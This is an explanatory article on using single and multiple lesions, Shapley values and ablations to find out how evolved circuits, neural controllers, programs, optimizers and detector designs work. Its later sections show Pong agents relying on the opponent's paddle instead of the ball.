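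A more systematic method is to list the ways the surroundings can vary, and then vary them on purpose. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, describe how Thompson did this after evolving his tone discriminator. He listed temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, the chip's packaging, its electronic surroundings, the load on its output, and the circuit's position on the chip. He then continued the evolution on five chips kept at the limits of these conditions, and a degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

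Thompson's list would have covered much of what Layzell encountered, since an oscilloscope is a load on the output, and the PCs and the soldering iron are part of the electronic surroundings. But the list had no entry for the order in which a computer sets the switches. Varying the conditions during evolution also restricts what the search can find. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), Bird, Layzell and colleagues accepted that constraints can make circuits more robust, but did not want to lose unconventional designs like the radio, which they regarded as a new kind of sensor.

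Some conditions, such as temperature, are easy to change and then restore on the same device. Whitley and colleagues heated the chip on which they had evolved their oscillator to 62 °C. The oscillator's frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the output fell to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. After they had refrigerated the chip to 7 °C, the normal output appeared only after several minutes, as the chip approached its usual operating temperature. The recoveries rule out permanent damage, which heating or cooling the chip without restoring its temperature could not have done. They do not explain how temperature affects the circuit, because returning the chip to its normal temperature reverses all the effects of heat or cold at once.

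For the radios, an experimenter could shield the board from the PCs, then use a generator to feed a signal like theirs into the board's tracks. If the high score disappeared with the shielding and returned with the generator, the signal alone would be enough to explain the score.

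## Why is removing one part at a time not enough?

When Layzell unplugged one of the two transistors in his evolved NOT gate, the score hardly changed. The gate may not have used that transistor, or either transistor may have been able to do the work alone, like the two detectors in the smoke alarm. Removing one transistor cannot distinguish these cases. Parts can also cancel each other's effects, so that removing one does damage but removing both does none. Multi-lesion analysis deals with both problems by removing parts in many combinations. This produces hundreds or thousands of scores, and the experimenter needs a way to work out each part's contribution from them.

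### Three units in six orders

Suppose a system has three units, A, B and C. It scores 1 if C and at least one of A and B are present, and 0 otherwise. Removing A or B alone leaves the score at 1, while removing C alone lowers it to 0. A system that relied only on C, with A and B disconnected, would give the same three results.

Removing A and B together would tell the two systems apart. We can divide the credit among the units by building the system from nothing, one unit at a time, and crediting each unit with the change in score when we add it. If the order is A, B, C, the system doesn't work until we add C, so C gets all the credit. If the order is C, A, B, the system starts working when we add A, and adding B changes nothing.

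| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/6** | **1/6** | **2/3** |

The averages are the units' Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, give the formula for lesion experiments. Let *v*(*S*) be the score when the parts in the set *S* are intact and all others are removed. The value of part *i* in a system of *n* parts is then:

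*γᵢ* = (1/*n*!) × sum over all orders *R* of [ *v*(*Sᵢ*(*R*) with *i* added) − *v*(*Sᵢ*(*R*)) ]

Here *Sᵢ*(*R*) is the set of parts that come before *i* in the order *R*, and *n*! is the number of possible orders, which is 6 for three parts.

Four conditions, or axioms, lead to this formula and no other:

- **Symmetry:** two parts that make the same difference to every combination of the others get the same value.
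- **Null player:** a part that never makes any difference gets zero.
- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the score of the intact system, if the system scores 0 with everything removed. Otherwise they add up to the difference between those two scores.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two separate scores, a part's value is the sum of its values for each.

Fakhar and Hilgetag list the first three, but they use the name "additivity" for efficiency.

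Although A's Shapley value is 1/6, removing only A from the intact system would not lower its score, because B would remain. The Shapley value averages A's contribution over damaged versions of the system, most of which will never occur in use. Removing A alone is enough to test whether the finished system needs it, but the result does not show that A plays no part in how the system works.

### The Performance Prediction Algorithm

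Researchers in Jerusalem and Tel Aviv developed multi-lesion methods around 2000 to analyse evolved neural networks that controlled simulated agents. Their Performance Prediction Algorithm assigns a contribution to each neuron so as to predict the network's performance after any combination of lesions. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000), in *Who Does What?*, describe each combination by a list *m* with one entry per neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is intact and 0 if they have lesioned it. They write *pₘ* for the network's measured performance under that combination, as a fraction of its intact performance. For a network of *N* neurons, the aim is to find the contributions *c* and the curve *f* that minimise this error:

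*E* = (1/2ᴺ) × sum over all *m* of [ *f*(*m* · *c*) − *pₘ* ]²

The term *m* · *c* sums the contributions of the intact neurons, and *f* turns that sum into a predicted performance. The function *f* never falls as the sum rises, but it can have flat and steep stretches, so it can describe a network that tolerates a few losses and then collapses. The contributions can be negative, and their absolute sizes add up to 1. *E* is the average squared error over all 2ᴺ possible combinations of lesions.

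Testing every combination would take too long, so the algorithm fits the contributions and the curve to a small sample. It starts with random contributions and alternates between two steps:

1. Holding the contributions fixed, it finds the never-falling curve that best fits the measured performances, and smooths it.
2. Holding the curve fixed, it adjusts the contributions to reduce the remaining error, in the way one would train a single artificial neuron, and rescales them.

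It repeats both steps until the error stops shrinking.

Aharonov-Barki and her co-authors first tried this on a ten-neuron network designed to mislead an analyst. Neurons 4 to 6 were partly redundant. When neurons 2 and 3 were both active, they changed how neuron 8 responded to its inputs. Neuron 10 produced the output and also fed back into the network. Neuron 9's activity correlated with performance but did not affect it. An analyst who relied on recordings of activity would have rated neuron 9 as important, and one who used single lesions would have missed neurons 4 to 6. The algorithm identified the roles of all ten neurons after training on 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations. On 230 test combinations, its predictions correlated with measured performance at 0.9978.

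The authors knew the right answers because they had built the network. They also tested the algorithm on evolved networks whose workings they had already studied. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, had evolved agents that looked for food on a grid. There was poison all over the grid, but food in only one corner. An agent sensed its own square and the three squares ahead, and had 150 steps to eat as much food and as little poison as it could. The successful agents all switched between two behaviours. They explored in straight lines until they found food, then grazed by turning to inspect anything beside them.

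One neuron, called a command neuron, controlled the switch between exploring and grazing. Clamping it active made an agent explore wherever it was, and clamping it silent made the agent graze. Some agents had no sensor for their position. In these agents, the command neuron fell silent whenever the agent ate and stayed silent for about five steps on average, until fluctuating signals from other neurons switched it on again. The agent therefore kept grazing as long as it kept finding food.

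In one such agent, researchers clamped each interneuron (a neuron between the inputs and the outputs) in turn at its average activity. Only clamping the command neuron noticeably reduced fitness. But when they analyzed the network, they found that the other interneurons jointly produced the fluctuating signals that the memory depended on. These interneurons also supplied other neurons with a steady background input, which clamping at the average would preserve. A ranking based on single lesions would have shown the command neuron as important and the others as idle.

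Removing something harmful can also make performance worse. Eating poison lowers an agent's score, but when the researchers took all the poison off the grid, performance dropped by 10 percent. Encounters with poison had supplied part of the fluctuation that switched the command neuron back on, and evolution had tuned the memory to the usual amount of fluctuation.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues applied the prediction algorithm to three of these controllers. The command neuron had a high contribution in all three. The neurons that drove the agent's movements contributed almost nothing in an agent with a position sensor, but contributed substantially in two agents whose memory used feedback from them. The researchers lesioned these neurons by disconnecting them from the rest of the network but left their control over movement intact, because the lesion would otherwise have paralysed the agent.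 The correlation between predicted and measured performance was above 0.99 for all three controllers, on 100 test combinations each. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) presents a successor to the algorithm and reports that it predicted the effects of multiple lesions much better than single-lesion results did.

Contributions that predict the results well may not be the only ones that do. In the three-unit example, contributions of 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C predict every result perfectly if the curve jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Contributions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 also predict every result if the jump lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The data therefore can't show whether C is three times as important as A, as in the first set, or only a third more important, as in the second.

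### Sampling the orders

The Shapley value removes this ambiguity because a full table of lesion results determines exactly one value for each part. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues based multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis on it in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). In its original form, the method needs the score for every combination of lesions. Testing all 1,024 combinations is practical for a controller with ten neurons, but each additional part doubles the number.

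One remedy is to predict the missing scores. Kaufman and colleagues did this with published data on a nematode worm, in which experimenters had used a laser to destroy pairs of sensory neurons. The eight pairs allow 256 combinations, of which the experimenters had tested 31, and a statistical model predicted the scores for the rest. In cross-validation, the model explained 65 to 80 percent of the variation in the worms' behaviour, depending on which chemical they were seeking. A Shapley value averages many predictions, so their errors tend to cancel out unless the model errs consistently in one direction.

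In a simulation, where another lesion takes only computing time, researchers can sample instead. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006), in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, introduced versions of the method for larger networks and tested them on foraging controllers with up to 100 elements. Researchers usually draw a random order, add the parts one by one, and record how much the score changes at each step. Each order gives one measurement per part, and averaging over many orders gives an unbiased estimate that becomes more precise with more orders.

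Sampling random orders of connections gives a different mix of lesions from sampling combinations directly. If an experimenter tossed a coin for each of 100 connections to decide whether to remove it, nearly every combination would remove between 35 and 65 of them. The sample would contain almost no lightly damaged networks, which are most like the intact system. In a random order, each connection is equally likely to take any position, so the sample includes every degree of damage equally often, as the formula requires.

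### The Space Invaders network

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single lesions with multi-lesion analysis on their evolved Space Invaders network, partly in response to an experiment in which lesioning each transistor of a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, had given misleading results. Their network had only 19 nodes and 51 links. The input nodes are labelled with negative numbers, and each of the six output nodes stands for one action. The researchers cut a link by making it pass on zero, and removed a node by cutting all of its links.

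The researchers first tested single lesions, having the network play 8,192 games with each one. Removing input node −1 or −9 did serious damage, while removing most other nodes did very little. Removing node 4 or node −5 raised the score. Among individual links, cutting the one from node 0 to itself did the most damage. Yet removing node 0 entirely, with all 11 of its links, had done almost no damage, so at least one of the other ten links must do harm once the self-link is gone.

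For the multi-lesion analysis, Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders of the nodes and 1,000 of the links, which required about 70,000 combinations of lesions. Testing the links exhaustively would have required more than two quadrillion combinations. In this analysis, node 0 was the most influential node, and its link to itself was the most influential link. Node −4 had a negative value, meaning that on average the network did better without it. The researchers traced this to node −4's link to node 0. Cutting that link alone had made no particular difference, so single lesions had given no reason to examine it. As a check, they repeated the analysis of the links with noise in place of the game, and no link had a substantial value.

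Recordings of the nodes' activity explained the result. Node 0 is the output for "no action". Node −4 excites node 0, but node 0 also inhibits itself, which keeps its activity low in the intact network. Other outputs can then exceed it, especially node 4, which produces one of the network's most frequent actions. Node 4 depends on input from node −1, whose activity tends to fall when node −4 becomes more active. Without its self-link, node 0 becomes overactive whenever node −4 excites it, and it overtakes node 4 as the input from node −1 fades. The player then stands still too often and scores badly.

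| | Input from node −4 intact | Input from node −4 cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-link intact** | Normal play | Normal play |
| **Self-link cut** | Too much "no action", and the score falls | Normal play |

A simplified calculation shows where the positive and negative values come from. It keeps the rest of the network intact and scores normal play as 1 and freezing as 0. The network plays normally with neither link. Adding the self-link and then the input from node −4 leaves the score at 1 throughout. Adding the input first lowers the score to 0, and adding the self-link then raises it back to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives +1/2 for the self-link and −1/2 for the input. The two values sum to zero because the network plays equally well with both links or with neither.

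Unlike the resistor in Gregory's radio, the self-link is a suppressor, but the first lesion could not show that. The evidence came from the recordings and from the second lesion, which removed what the link was suppressing. Fakhar and Hilgetag call the arrangement costly and suboptimal, because evolution added a link to cancel the harmful input when it could have deleted the input. The score depends on the self-link only while that input is present.

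The explanation accounts for the links better than the nodes. Removing node 0 always removes both its self-link and its input from node −4, which should do no harm if the explanation is right. The node's high value must therefore come from combinations in which other nodes are also missing, and the two links don't explain what happens in those. They also don't explain why removing node 4 raised the score, even though cutting its input from node −1 was among the more damaging link lesions.

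A second lesion can restore what the first one damaged. Neurologists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, or a Sprague effect, after James Sprague's experiments on cats in the 1960s. *Seeing without a Scene* describes how Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain. The cat then ignored things on the opposite side. Removing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the other side of the brain relieved the problem. One explanation is that the two sides inhibit each other, so the first lesion frees the intact side from inhibition, and that side then suppresses the damaged one too strongly. Human cases are rare, but *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* cites a patient who ignored the left side after damage to the right parietal lobe and recovered after a second lesion in the left frontal lobe.

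In a living brain, healing or relearning might contribute to such a recovery. Fakhar and Hilgetag's network could do neither, because its connection strengths were fixed. Inhibition between competing outputs was enough to produce the recovery.

They also found that a second measurement can lend false support to a single-lesion ranking. For each single lesion, they calculated how much it changed the correlations between the nodes' activities. The lesions that changed these correlations most also tended to reduce the score most, but the changes showed no association with the Shapley values. The two measurements agreed because both recorded the effects of the same single lesions, and neither could show what would happen after a second one.

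### Interactions between two parts

Averaging discards information even when the average is exact. Suppose a system has two parts and works if either is present. Each part has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the values would be the same if the system needed both parts. A ranking by Shapley value alone would not distinguish these two systems, but single lesions would, because the first still works after losing one part and the second fails.

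Kaufman and colleagues describe a measure that recovers the difference. It treats parts *i* and *j* as one compound part, calculates that part's Shapley value, and subtracts the value that each has when the other is missing:

*I*(*i*, *j*) = *γ*(*i* and *j* together) − *γ*(*i* without *j*) − *γ*(*j* without *i*)

If either part alone is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the negative sign indicates redundancy. If the system needs both parts, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, which indicates synergy, meaning that the parts do more together than separately. In the three-unit example, the interaction is −1/2 between A and B and +1/2 between A and C.

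For the simplified pair of links in the Space Invaders network, the joint value is 0, the self-link alone is worth 0, and the input from node −4 alone is worth −1, so the interaction is +1. When Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated interactions for all pairs of links in the real network, this pair stood out as strongly synergistic. They also found a few strongly redundant pairs and several other paradoxical effects. A link counted as paradoxical if its value was negative when its partner was missing and positive when its partner was intact.

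The number of such effects is uncertain. There are 1,275 pairs of links, so the researchers sampled only 100 orders for each calculation instead of 1,000. To reduce false positives, they ignored any interaction within two standard deviations of the average, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. A pairwise measure also averages over the state of all the other parts, so it can miss an effect that depends on three or more parts. Fakhar and Hilgetag expect larger groups to be harder to interpret and to take more computation to analyse.

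### From a ranking to a mechanism

A Shapley value measures how much a part contributes to a score, but not what the part computes. Fakhar and Hilgetag regard ranking parts by this value as a first step in choosing which ones to study. They needed the wiring diagram and the activity recordings to discover that node 0's self-link holds back the "no action" output.

In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin (2006) used a foraging task in which an agent had to wait on a piece of food for an exact number of steps before eating it. Some of the networks had neurons that could build up voltage over several steps. To find the connections that did the counting, the researchers disrupted combinations of connections and measured how often the agent went on to eat. They did this only while the agent stood on food, so its ability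 to find food stayed intact. They replaced each disrupted connection's signal with random firing at the usual average rate instead of silencing it.

In an agent that waited for seven steps, the connections with significant values involved only four of the ten neurons. This narrowed the search but did not show how the agent counted, so the researchers examined the firing of those neurons step by step. Neuron 7 accumulated voltage from the third step to the fifth and fired on the sixth, which made the agent close its mouth on the seventh and eat.

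Neuron 7's ability to accumulate voltage changed its firing in only about 3 percent of the steps in the agent's life, yet it mattered more to performance than the same ability in any other neuron. In neurons 5 and 8, this ability changed the firing much more often but had little effect on performance. Someone who had only a recording of the activity would have picked the wrong neurons. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in a network trained to continue an irregular signal, described in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*. One node's activity barely fluctuated, but the node made a large contribution to the output because later operations transformed its signal.

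They also point out that a single value doesn't show when a part matters. A cellist who plays an outstanding short solo may receive a modest value for the whole concert, because the other cellists play the same notes as the soloist for the rest of the evening. They therefore calculate a separate value for each node at every moment of the output. The nodes' values at each moment add up to the output at that moment, so they show which nodes produced which part of the signal.

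Exact calculation soon becomes infeasible as systems grow, but sampling and a suitable choice of parts have made the method usable on systems much larger than small evolved controllers. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They treated each of the 256 experts as one part. Some were redundant, and removing one of them raised the model's accuracy.

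## What have removals shown about evolved controllers, programs and designs?

Multi-lesion analysis ranks the parts of a system. Researchers have also used removals to shrink robot controllers, computer programs and designs for gravitational-wave detectors until they were small enough to read. The smaller versions are easier to explain, but some of the steps that shrink a solution also change how it works.

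### A robot that told a triangle from a rectangle

In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved controllers for a robot that hung from a moving frame at the University of Sussex. The controller, a small neural network, received only the average brightness of three circular patches of the camera's 64-by-64-pixel image. Each average was calculated from 25 pixels and expressed on a scale from 0 to 15. The size and position of the patches evolved along with the network's wiring.

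The researchers fixed a white paper triangle and a white paper rectangle, equally tall and wide, to a dark wall. A controller gained points by approaching the triangle and lost points near the rectangle. After about 15 generations, the best controllers reached the triangle from all four starting positions.

Harvey and colleagues then traced the network's feedback loops and the paths from its visual inputs, without lesioning it, and set aside everything that played no part in the behaviour. What remained used only two of the three patches, so the robot steered by two numbers drawn from at most 50 of the image's 4,096 pixels.

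The robot drove straight ahead when patch 2 was bright and patch 1 was dark, and turned in the other cases that the researchers describe. It often lined up with the edge of the rectangle, but both patches became bright as it came closer, so it turned away towards the triangle. Patch 1 could also become bright on the way to the triangle, but because of the triangle's shape and the positions of the patches, a slight turn darkened it again and the robot drove on. The controller relied on a difference between these two sheets of paper that was enough for the task. The researchers tested it from many starting points but report no tests with other shapes, so it may not have been able to recognise triangles in general.

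They also analysed a controller that approached a small white target, and found that it depended on a software error. The error had disabled the robot's touch sensors and left one of their inputs producing random noise, which the network fed into the loops that made the robot turn on the spot when it saw nothing bright. Repairing the sensors could therefore have damaged the controller, much as fixing a faulty power wire stopped some of the evolved circuits at NASA from working.

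Changes in the surroundings revealed other dependencies without any analysis of the network. Controllers that evolved in daylight worked badly under artificial light at night, and vice versa. The search had tested each one for only about three minutes, so none had to work in both kinds of light. When the researchers changed the starting position or moved the target, some controllers steered toward spots of reflected light on the walls.

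### Knocking out the instructions of a program

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, lesioned every part of an evolved digital organism, a program that copies itself with occasional errors and competes with others for processing time. Programs earned extra time by computing logical functions of 32-digit binary numbers. The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the digits of two numbers match and a 0 wherever they differ. The experiment began with a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but compute none of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations.

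In one population, the researchers took the first program that could compute EQU and replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with a null instruction, which does nothing and leaves the others in place. Some instructions modify the one immediately before them, so deleting an instruction could have made a modifier act on a new neighbour. Deletion would also have shortened the program, and a program's length affected how much processing time it received. The "no operation" instruction that programs already contained would not have been a neutral replacement, because it could act as a modifier.

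Replacing any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU. The researchers checked every function after each knockout and found that 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions, so EQU had evolved largely from code that already performed other functions.

Lenski and colleagues repeated the analysis on the first EQU program from each of the 23 successful populations. The number of necessary instructions ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. The lowest count looked too low, because the shortest program they could write by hand to compute EQU had 19 instructions. They examined the evolved program and found that it was partly redundant, so single knockouts had missed some of the instructions it used. They therefore treat all their counts as minimum estimates.

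They had also saved each program's ancestors, as Thompson had done with his circuits. In the population they studied most closely, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU had destroyed the ability to compute a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. To find out whether this harmful mutation was there only by chance, the researchers reversed it in the program that had just gained EQU. The program lost EQU, so the mutation had been necessary. Restoring the ancestor's instruction in this way tests whether a particular change mattered, while substituting a null instruction tests whether the program needs anything at that position.

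Lenski and colleagues also removed rewards from the search. Taking away the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions made little difference, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, so no single simpler function was an essential stepping stone. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it. Unlike the knockouts, which show what the finished program needs, these results concern how EQU can evolve.

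### Deleting statements from learning algorithms

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved whole machine-learning algorithms from empty programs and basic mathematical operations. Each program had one function to set up its variables, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The task was to tell apart two classes of small images. The best program got 84.06 percent of test images right, compared with 82.22 percent for a simple hand-designed neural network.

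The researchers first deleted instructions that could not affect the predictions, such as one that filled a variable with random numbers that nothing used. They then picked out six sections of code that looked interesting, deleted each in turn, retuned all the program's constants and measured its accuracy. Deleting two of the sections made no significant difference. The other four deletions had these effects:

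| Deleted section | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Combining the weights from all training steps | −4.11 |
| Multiplying parts of the input together | −1.46 |
| Scaling each correction to a standard size | −1.20 |
| Adding noise to the input | −0.16 |

The loss from deleting the noise is small, given that the program's test accuracy varied by about 0.10 points between runs with different random numbers. But Real and colleagues also did the reverse experiment, a knock-in. They inserted each of the four sections into simpler algorithms, and each section improved those too.

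The researchers retuned the constants after each deletion, so some of these losses may be smaller than they would have been with the finished program's constants.

The most valuable section relies on how the researchers ran the programs. During training, the prediction and learning functions run alternately. At the end of each prediction, the program replaces its current weights with the sum of all its weights so far, and the learning function then restores the current weights. During the final test only the prediction function runs, so the sum stays in place, and the program uses it without any instruction that checks whether training is over. Averaging weights is an established technique, and for this task a sum gives the same answers as an average. But this method of switching to the sum would not work in a system that called the functions in a different order.

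### Cutting an optimizer down to six statements

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues evolved an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. They started from AdamW, a widely used optimizer, and scored each candidate by how well it trained small models.

Towards the end of a search, about 70 percent of a typical program's statements were dead code, which could not affect its output. The researchers allowed dead code because each mutation changes only one statement. If an improvement needs two new statements, the first may do nothing until the second is added.

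A simple procedure finds most dead code without running the program. It goes through the statements in order and records, for each variable, every statement that contributed to its value. Any statement missing from the records of the final outputs is dead.

The raw program that became the optimizer Lion had 21 statements. Automatic removal of dead code and some tidying left 12, and Chen and colleagues reduced these to six by hand:

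- One statement stored a value in memory, but the next training step overwrote the value before anything read it. The automatic procedure had missed this because it examined only one step and counted the memory as an output.
- Two statements, a clipping function and an arcsine, did affect the output. The researchers deleted them because they saw no drop in quality.
- Three statements squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result. This always gives +1 or −1, so a single sign function could replace them.
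- Two statements updated the memory in a roundabout way, and the researchers merged their effect into one.

The core of Lion is two lines, where *g* is the gradient (the direction and size of the correction suggested by the latest data) and *m* is the momentum (a running average of past gradients):

*update* = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)

*new m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

The full algorithm also shrinks the weights slightly at each step and multiplies the update by a learning rate. It stores one running average instead of the two that AdamW stores. For one image model, this reduced the number of chips needed for training from 16 to 8.

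The second line differs slightly from what the search found. The raw program's constants were about 0.9 and 1.109, which give *new m* = 0.998*m* + 0.002*g*. Chen and colleagues rounded 1.109 to 1.1, which changes the coefficients to 0.99 and 0.01. The influence of an old gradient fades over about 100 steps in their version, compared with about 560 with the original constants. Lion is therefore similar but not identical to the evolved program, so the evidence that it works well has to come from tests of Lion itself.

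In a further removal, Chen and colleagues used a single constant in both lines, and accuracy on an image-recognition benchmark fell from 79.46 percent to about 78.2 percent, below AdamW's 78.89 percent. Lion's advantage in this test therefore depended on having two different constants. It is less clear why the sign function helps. Chen and colleagues suggest that it adds noise, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. In one comparison, a model trained with Lion had a higher training error than one trained with AdamW but was about 2 points more accurate on new images. This fits their suggestion but does not rule out other explanations.

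### Code that helps only on the search's own tasks

A deletion test on the tasks used in the search cannot show whether a statement will be useful on other tasks. Some programs in *AutoML-Zero* set their learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, equal to the length of a particular vector. That length happened to be a good learning rate on the search tasks, so deleting the statement that set it would have made the program worse there, and the statement would have looked essential. But on images with more dimensions the length changed, and accuracy could drop dramatically. Real and colleagues restored the performance by replacing the expression with a constant that they could tune for the new data.

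| Kind of statement | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot affect the output | Random numbers that nothing uses | Trace which statements the output depends on |
| Affects the output but not the score | The clipping function in Lion's raw program | Delete it and measure the score |
| Helps only on the search tasks | A learning rate copied from a vector's length | Test the program on different tasks |

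Whole programs can also fit the search tasks too closely. Chen and colleagues tested candidates on a task about 500 times larger than those used in the search. During a run, scores on the larger task could start to fall while scores on the search tasks kept rising, and in half of 50 runs this happened early. The team therefore selected programs in stages, using larger and larger tasks, before simplifying the winner.

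### Programs written by language models

In newer systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program and an evolutionary search keeps the better versions. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) analyses records of such searches. About 30 percent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. This share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs.

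The same study took a single program from partway through a search on mathematical problems and tuned its adjustable numbers automatically. The tuned program often equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. On these problems, much of the late progress apparently came from better values for these numbers, which ordinary tuning could have supplied. On another benchmark, ALE, two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems.

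*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve run that tried about 2,500 designs for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. A good program from early in the run was a fairly simple probe followed by one extra layer, while a program from the end had complicated gating and regularization. The early program would be a useful guide for simplifying the late one. An experimenter could remove the additions to see which of them improve results on data the search did not use.

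Some systems do part of this analysis during the search. *DiSciPLE* (2025), which evolves programs for scientific questions about images, includes a simplification step. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) points out that a language model cannot tell from a single score which part of a long program made the difference. After every evaluation, its method splits the new program and its parent into functions and constants. This made the search faster and more consistent and led to better programs.

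Researchers can also ablate the search itself, as Lenski and colleagues did when they removed rewards. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), a naive version of the search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system on one problem about packing circles into a square. *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (2026) compares a full search with several reduced ones, including one in which every new program was a mutation of the same starting program. The researchers ran each version only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. Neither experiment shows which lines of a finished program its performance depends on.

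### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space and time. The LIGO observatory detects them by sending laser light down two 4-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched by computer for better layouts. They started from a grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter surrounded by mirrors. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and the search can in effect remove a mirror by making it as transparent as possible. The search kept a pool of designs, adjusted the promising ones to improve their simulated sensitivity, and deleted elements that made no difference.

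The researchers calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies across the range of interest. When they used fewer, the search produced designs with very narrow resonances at exactly the tested frequencies. These designs scored well but would have missed signals at frequencies in between.

Krenn and colleagues report 50 designs that outperformed LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, even after the team tuned Voyager for the same signals. But their breakdown by signal type adds up to 59, which is also the number in their chart of the collection.

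To simplify the most promising designs, the researchers set the transparency of each mirror to its maximum or minimum and kept the change if it had little effect. They removed unnecessary spaces between components in the same way. This usually eliminated most of the lasers. Some of the remaining sections carried almost none of the gravitational-wave signal but supplied light to the rest of the detector, so they replaced each of these with a laser of the same intensity and phase. Finally, they adjusted the whole design again to suit its smaller set of parts.

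The researchers explained three designs in detail. The one for supernovae includes a pair of 10-gram mirrors, light enough for a laser to push. To measure the effect of this pressure, the researchers simulated the design again with every mirror given infinite mass, so that light could not move any of them. Light pressure turned out to make the signal about 1,000 times stronger while increasing the noise only a little. The test removed this effect from all the mirrors at once, so it does not by itself show that the 10-gram pair was responsible. That part of the explanation rests on the known physics of light trapped between movable mirrors.

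The all-purpose design sends a little light from a filter back into the main detector. Closing that path reduced the sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4. The third design, for signals from merged neutron stars, is the least intuitive. The researchers simplified it to a version with half the original's sensitivity, so their explanation doesn't cover what produced the rest.

Simplification also revealed a problem that the score had not covered. The simplified designs had too much thermal noise, caused by the random motion of atoms in the mirror coatings, so Krenn and colleagues had to optimise them again with the minimum distance between components raised from 10 centimetres to 5 metres.

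The remaining designs, 56 by the larger count, went through only the automatic simplification. Krenn and colleagues noticed that most of the designs they examined share an unusual way of feeding laser light into the arms, but they did not work out in detail how the others achieve their sensitivity. They published the whole collection so other physicists could look for new ideas in it.

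## What happens when a trained agent loses information it should or should not need?

Most trained agents run on networks far too large to reduce to a few readable lines, as Chen and colleagues did with Lion, so researchers often leave the network alone and change its inputs, for example by hiding an object or blanking out an instruction. Well-known agents have shown both warning signs from the table in the first section: failing without something irrelevant and succeeding without something essential.

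### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. To return the ball, a player needs to see only the ball and its own paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of agent trained on Pong and eight other games. One was an ordinary neural network that received the screen image. The other, called a SCoBot, received a list of objects and their positions, calculated relations such as the distances between them, and chose its action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. The tree for Pong showed that the agent was using the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball.

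This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle follows the ball with only a small delay, and their vertical positions have a correlation above 0.99. An agent that lines up with the other paddle is therefore almost lined up with the ball. The paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on screen. An earlier paper, *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), suggested that agents trained against a ball-tracking opponent used its paddle as an extra clue.

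Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Both kinds of agent's scores fell to the level of random play. This test was especially useful for the ordinary networks because they have no tree to read. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's choice, had marked the ball and both paddles, so the networks had seemed to focus on the right things.

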